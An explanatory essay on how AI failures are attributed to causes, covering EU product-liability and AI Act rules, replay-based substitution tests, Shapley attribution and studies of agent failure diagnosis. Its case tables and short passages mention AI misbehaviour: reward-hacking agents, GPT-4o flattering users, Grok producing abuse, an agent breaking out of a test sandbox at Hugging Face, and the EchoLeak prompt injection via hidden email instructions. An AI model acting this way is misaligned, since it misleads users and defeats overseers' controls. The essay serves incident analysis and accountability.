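Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that companies first supply or put into service in the EU after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed it, so the new rules include products that first go on sale on 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's commentary, notes that a substantial modification or update after the starting date may bring them under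 the new rules. A chatbot from 2025 might therefore come under the new rules after a major retraining.

EU countries also have to write the directive into national law. Jones Day reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so and ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. The United Kingdom is considering a similar change. Its Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 about treating software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

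### Products that keep learning

Some products continue to learn after sale. Suppose a household robot adjusts its weights to suit its owner's routine and, after six months, learns to take a short cut down the stairs at a dangerous speed. The manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory and learned the dangerous behaviour in the owner's home.

That argument will probably fail if the manufacturer can update the robot's software, because the exception for software under the manufacturer's control applies. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* likewise says that manufacturers may remain liable for defects that arise through machine learning after the product is supplied.

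The case is harder when a robot learns entirely by itself and the manufacturer can no longer update it. If the robot is outside the manufacturer's control, the later-defect defence may be available. But the owner could answer that the robot was already defective when it was sold, because a safe design would not have let it learn harmful behaviour. Article 7 supports this answer by requiring courts to consider how a product's ability to continue learning affects it.

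The disagreement is about whether the defect arose when the robot gained the capacity to learn something dangerous or when it learned it. Avižienis and colleagues would call the capacity a dormant fault that the owner's routine activated. A chatbot that stores memories about its users while its weights stay fixed raises much the same problem. Because Article 7 also covers a product's ability to acquire new features, the developer could not avoid the article just by proving that no weights had changed.

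A manufacturer has a separate defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. If the product remains under the manufacturer's control, knowledge gained after the first sale also counts. A developer could not rely on this defence just because its own tests had missed a shortcut. Researchers have published many examples of shortcuts and ways to look for them, so the developer would have to show that nobody could have found this one with the knowledge then available.

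### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone comes to harm. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) explains that these duties increase with a system's level of risk, while compensation remains mostly a matter for national law. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

The Act divides duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. For high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine and hiring, the main differences are:

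| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use suitable data for training and testing | Use relevant and representative input data, where it controls them |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| Operation | Supply instructions and monitor performance after release | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and stop using it if it appears dangerous |
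| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities | Inform the provider first, then the authorities |

This resembles the two-phase division, but the provider's duties extend well into the performance phase. If Epic sold its sepsis model in Europe, it would have to consider both the training data and the model's later performance. A hospital could not ignore many false alarms just because Epic had trained the model.

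The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, not on the phase in which the cause arose. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. A provider may therefore have to report a death before its engineers know whether the model, a server or an operator caused it.

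The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

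Under the AI Act, a deployer can also become a provider, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Similarly, under the European Union's liability directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service becomes liable as a manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This defence suits a machine with separate parts better than a neural network. A company that has trained someone else's model further may struggle to identify any unaffected part, because the extra training can change weights throughout the model.

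## What the cases share: testing a cause by replacing one part

To blame or repair part of a system, somebody has to know when the fault entered it, when the failure appeared and where a change would remove it. In most of the cases so far, these were different times and places:

| Case | When the fault entered | When the failure appeared | Where it was repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia networks | Training, through the mix of hospitals | Tests on another hospital's X-rays | No known repair; the remedy would be different training data |
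| Circling bicycle | Training, through the reward | Training | Training |
| CoinRun agent | Training, through the coin's fixed position | Tests with the coin moved | Training levels |
| Thai words in Claude's answers | Use, through a server configuration | Use | Server configuration |
| Claude's missing tokens | Writing of the compiler, before use | Use, after engineers removed a workaround | Sampling software |
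| Epic model's poor ranking | Training labels and inputs | Use | A new version of the model |
| Epic model's false alarms in April 2020 | Training, use or both | Use | The hospital switched the model off |
| Uber crash | Software design, the car's configuration and supervision | A test drive on a public road | Software, radar and safety management |
| Tay's dictated messages | A feature built before release | Use | Microsoft withdrew the chatbot |
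| GPT-4o's flattery | Training between releases | Use | System prompt, then weights |
| Grok's abuse in July 2025 | Restored instructions, and possibly training | Use | Instructions and surrounding software |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Design and isolation of the test, and possibly training | Testing, before release of the main model | Test, sandbox, monitoring and rewards |

The two-phase division gives a single answer to all three questions. That answer fits the bicycle case, where everything happened in training, and the Thai words case, where everything happened in use. It does not fit GPT-4o, because the fault entered in training, users encountered it in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI's first fix was to change the instructions.

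Where engineers repair a fault is a poor guide to where it originated, because they choose repairs partly for speed and cost. The hospital in Michigan, for example, stopped the sepsis model's false alarms without changing the model.

### Replaying a failure with one part changed

Dates alone don't show that a suspected fault caused a failure. An investigator can check this with a substitution test, which means replacing one part of the failed system while holding the rest fixed, to see whether the failure disappears. The researchers who swapped inference engines during training did this, and so did xAI when it removed lines from Grok's instructions. A full test of a language model would have five steps:

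1. Replay the failed input with nothing changed. The model draws its words at random, so the investigator has to do this many times and record how often it fails. This requires the complete input, including any instructions, files and web pages that the software supplied, and the exact version and settings.
2. Replace the model with an earlier or differently trained one, in the same software and with the same instructions. This requires a second set of weights and permission to run it on the company's system.
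3. Put the original model back and replace the serving software, for example with a slower program that calculates exactly. This requires the weights and a copy of the software that failed.
4. Put the original software back and replace the instructions, all at once or line by line. This requires knowing the instructions and being able to edit them.
5. Put the original instructions back and change one feature of the input, such as the metal token on an X-ray. Anyone who can use the product can do this, but they need some idea of which feature to change.

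Suppose a chatbot answers a certain post with abuse in 40 of 100 replays. Replacing one part at a time changes that count to 38 with different serving software, 3 with the chatbot's old instructions and 2 with an older model. The instructions and the model both made a difference, but the serving software probably didn't, since a difference of two replays could easily be due to chance.

The unchanged replay matters because a system may succeed on a second attempt by chance. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restarted failed runs of office-work agents at random steps, beginning with the action the agent had originally taken. The agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Someone who had made an irrelevant change before restarting them might have credited those successes to the change.

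A replay can also differ from the original run without anybody noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated task at 24 points and restored each one into five new copies of the program. The task's tools failed at random. The five copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

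This experiment did not use a language model, and the task ended with the same result every time, so it is unclear how much such differences matter for real agents. But an investigator who compares copies only with each other would miss them.

### What outsiders cannot replace

Outsiders can usually change only the input. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, observe that public incident databases depend on news reports and voluntary submissions, which leave out the logs and system details needed to find a cause. Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private information by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public notices don't show whether Copilot misclassified the instructions as a user's request or classified them as malicious and followed them anyway, and the two failures need different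 repairs.

Companies have some good reasons to withhold the missing material, since logs contain users' private messages and the software may be a trade secret. They also have little incentive to publish findings that embarrass them. Some of the evidence is deleted anyway. At the time, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and it had agreements with some business customers to keep nothing.

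Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep full logs for a set period, or longer when an incident needs investigating, and record what changes with each new version. For serious incidents, they suggest secure access, perhaps on the developer's premises. METR had nearly this kind of access during its six days at OpenAI, but it did not cover the models' training. Outsiders can investigate open-weight models more easily, because anyone can download them and run them on other software. They would still need the operator's instructions and the input on which the model failed.

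### When two causes need each other

Even with full access, the substitution test may not give a single answer. Suppose a diagnostic model has a defect from training, and the hospital then changes its scanners. The error rates are:

| | Original environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4% | 6% |
| Defective model | 5% | 20% |

The model defect and the changed environment together add 16 points to the error rate. The defect adds 1 point if counted first, from 4% to 5%, and 14 if counted last, from 6% to 20%. The changed environment adds 2 points if counted first and 15 if counted last.

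A substitution test begins with the failed system, so it produces the larger figures. Replacing the model removes 14 points and bringing back the old scanners removes 15. These add up to 29, although there were only 16 to remove, because most of the added error occurs only when both causes are present:

20 − 5 − 6 + 4 = 13 points

The accounting identity for error rates has the same difficulty, since it assigns these joint points to whichever change comes last. One way to avoid choosing an order is the Shapley value, which the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. It averages what each part adds over every possible order:

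- model: (1 + 14) / 2 = 7.5 points
- environment: (2 + 15) / 2 = 8.5 points

The shares add up to 16 and nobody has to pick an order. The Shapley value gives people a consistent rule for dividing a total once they have agreed on the list of parts.

But the Shapley value simply splits the 13 joint points equally, 6.5 to each side, which adds no information about them. If a death required two faults, so that repairing either would have prevented it, the Shapley value assigns half to each fault, whatever the faults were. It also doesn't predict the effect of a repair. An engineer who corrects the model while the new scanners remain in place will remove 14 points, not the 7.5 that the Shapley value assigns to the model.

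The shares also depend on how people divide the system into parts. Suppose the changed environment consists of a new scanner and new patients, and neither has any effect without the other. The Shapley value then gives about 5.3 points each to the model, the scanner and the patients. The model's share has fallen from 7.5, although neither the model nor any of the four error rates has changed.

The calculation also cannot show who was at fault, because a hospital that ignored the manufacturer's warning about new scanners could have the same error rates as one that never received the warning.

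The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the model, software, instructions and input can each be original or replaced, and each of the 16 combinations needs many replays. Jaineet Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates Shapley values for the steps of an agent's run rather than for these four parts. So far, Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases with known answers.

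### How well people and models find the cause

In most studies of failed agents, researchers look for the action in a run that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a data set, Who&When, of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. They define the decisive error as the earliest action that, if replaced with a correct one, would turn the failure into a success. This is a substitution test in principle, but three experts identified the errors by reading logs rather than rerunning the systems. The work took the experts about 84 hours, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

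Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same errors. GPT-4o named the agent that the experts had chosen in 53.5% of cases when it saw the whole log at once. It found the exact step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but was right in only 14.2% of cases, little better than the 11.6% or so expected from choosing steps at random. All three figures average the results for short logs of at most 10 steps and longer ones of up to 130. GPT-4o was more useful for finding patterns, because its answers correctly showed which agent in one system made the most decisive errors.

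Newer models seem to do somewhat better. In *ReCast* (2026), three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, went step by step through logs from Who&When and a similar collection, TraceElephant. They found the correct step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the type of log.

MAST, another project from 2025, describes the failure of a whole run instead of looking for one step, so it has no comparable step accuracy. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, its researchers derived 14 kinds of failure from 150 logs. They have since applied the scheme to more than 1,600 logs. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), they concluded that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as individual models' mistakes.

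MAST's labels describe failures more than they identify causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that one kind, a failure to check the work properly, is also frequent in successful runs. MAST's researchers changed the design of systems and improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%. This is evidence that the design mattered, but it doesn't confirm the label on any particular run.

Low accuracy may partly reflect disagreement about the right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, two analysts blamed different steps because one expected the agents to start by searching the web, while the other thought it reasonable to start by writing code. The researchers also asked language models the same question several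 times and found that the models' varied answers matched the experts' fairly well. They conclude that earlier tests underrated the models by allowing only one correct answer. That is plausible, though an explanation can match an expert's and still be wrong.

High accuracy can be misleading too. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was correct 67% to 96% of the time in their tests, though a program can follow this rule without reading the log. They also replayed 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and looked for a decisive action, after which the correct steps could no longer complete the task. Only 66 of the runs, or 11%, contained one. In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, often by handing the customer over to a person.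 By convention, the label for those runs goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. On the failures with a confirmed decisive action, naming the last step did little better than chance.

Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, inserts one known error into a run, so its 12,326 labels don't depend on annotators' guesses. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes one Who&When Pro system in which the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error. A model could learn to find the error by looking for where the reasoning stops, a shortcut like the metal token on the X-rays.

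Canale and Soulis avoided labels altogether. They gave 13 models the logs of 62 failures by agents doing simulated office work for an online shop, and asked each model for one replacement action. They then restored the run to the point just before that action, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. To score the diagnosis, they subtracted the agent's success rate when it repeated its original action from the same point:

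causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

In one failed run, the agent had not sent a customer a correct email about compensation. Seven models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts. When it repeated its original action instead, it succeeded in one of five, so these diagnoses scored 80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, although it would have succeeded in three of five without the change, so this diagnosis scored −60. A test that allowed an error of one step would have counted this diagnosis as correct.

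The best average was 51.3 points, from Grok 4.7, and the lowest was 32.3. The differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Successful repairs are much better evidence of useful diagnosis than agreement with a label, but these results come from a simulated shop that Canale and Soulis could restore exactly, and from failures they selected because the agents repeated them. They also point out that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause. For example, a correct final email can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier.

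Such tests are still rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a run midway and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

Even a perfect score on these tests would not identify the phase of a failure, because the tests replace an action but keep the same model, software and instructions. The agent may have written a bad email because of its training, an ambiguous instruction or a faulty server, and correcting the email would help in all three cases.

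### Two rival classifications

Other writers classify failures without dividing them into learning and performance. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguish:

- robustness failures, in which abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction;
- specification failures, in which a system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended;
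- assurance failures, in which people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs.

In one pair of invented scenarios, software that controls power stations causes two blackouts. The first is a robustness failure, because an engineer accidentally feeds the software false data about the electricity supply. The second is a specification failure, because the software pursues profit in a heat wave without accounting for wear on the turbines.

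In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) selected 283 real incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them into four groups. Two of these groups roughly match the two-phase division. Engineering failures include bad design, bad implementation and missing safety features. Failures after deployment include poor robustness, attacks and unanticipated interactions.

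The other two groups cover cases that the division leaves out. One is tasks that no amount of training could make possible, such as identifying criminals from their faces. The other is false claims about a product. For example, the company ScaleFactor advertised software that could replace accountants, but human accountants did most of the work.

Raji and colleagues classified the Epic sepsis model and the Uber crash themselves. The other entries below are inferences from the definitions:

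| Case | Arnold and Toner's types | Raji and colleagues' types |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Specification or robustness | Design or robustness |
| Thai words in Claude's answers | Assurance at most | Implementation |
| Epic model's poor ranking | Specification | Implementation (their own choice) |
| Epic model's false alarms in April 2020 | Robustness | Robustness |
| Uber crash | Robustness and assurance | Missing safety features (their own choice) |
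| Grok's abuse in July 2025 | Specification or robustness | Implementation or unanticipated interactions |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Specification and assurance | Design and missing safety features |

Arnold and Toner's scheme handles the false alarms of April 2020 better than the two-phase division does. The model received unfamiliar inputs during the pandemic, so this was a robustness failure whether one blames the training or the change in patients. But CoinRun is hard to classify under the scheme, because an unexpected input revealed that the agent had the wrong goal. The Thai words are also hard to classify. The users' questions were ordinary and the model's objective was sound, so the scheme covers only Anthropic's slowness to detect the problem, which it counts as an assurance failure.

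Raji and colleagues can classify the Thai words as an implementation failure, because that category includes any badly built component. But the category is so broad that it also includes corrupt training data and inadequate testing, which need different remedies. They put Epic's model there because its testing before release may have been insufficient. Insufficient testing would explain why nobody caught the fault, but not how billing codes and antibiotic orders produced it.

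Their classification of the Uber crash also depends on which cause they judged most important. They considered the missing safeguards a more serious hazard than the software's failure to detect a pedestrian. They say the NTSB found these missing safeguards to be a probable cause, but the NTSB listed them only as contributing factors.

*AI Failures* (Banerjee and Chanda, 2020) adds a category for hardware that does not work properly in its surroundings. In one example, a boy unlocked his mother's phone with his own face under certain bedroom lighting. This category does not cover Claude's serving faults, which were in the software.

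Both schemes place some of the hard cases better than the two-phase division does, but neither can put the Uber crash or the Hugging Face break-in under one heading without leaving out an important cause. Ezell and colleagues allow a cause to have more than one label, and advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy. Their example is a badly chosen reward, which a developer could treat as a defect in the system or as a poor description of the task. The developer might redesign the reward in the first case and state the goal more clearly in the second.
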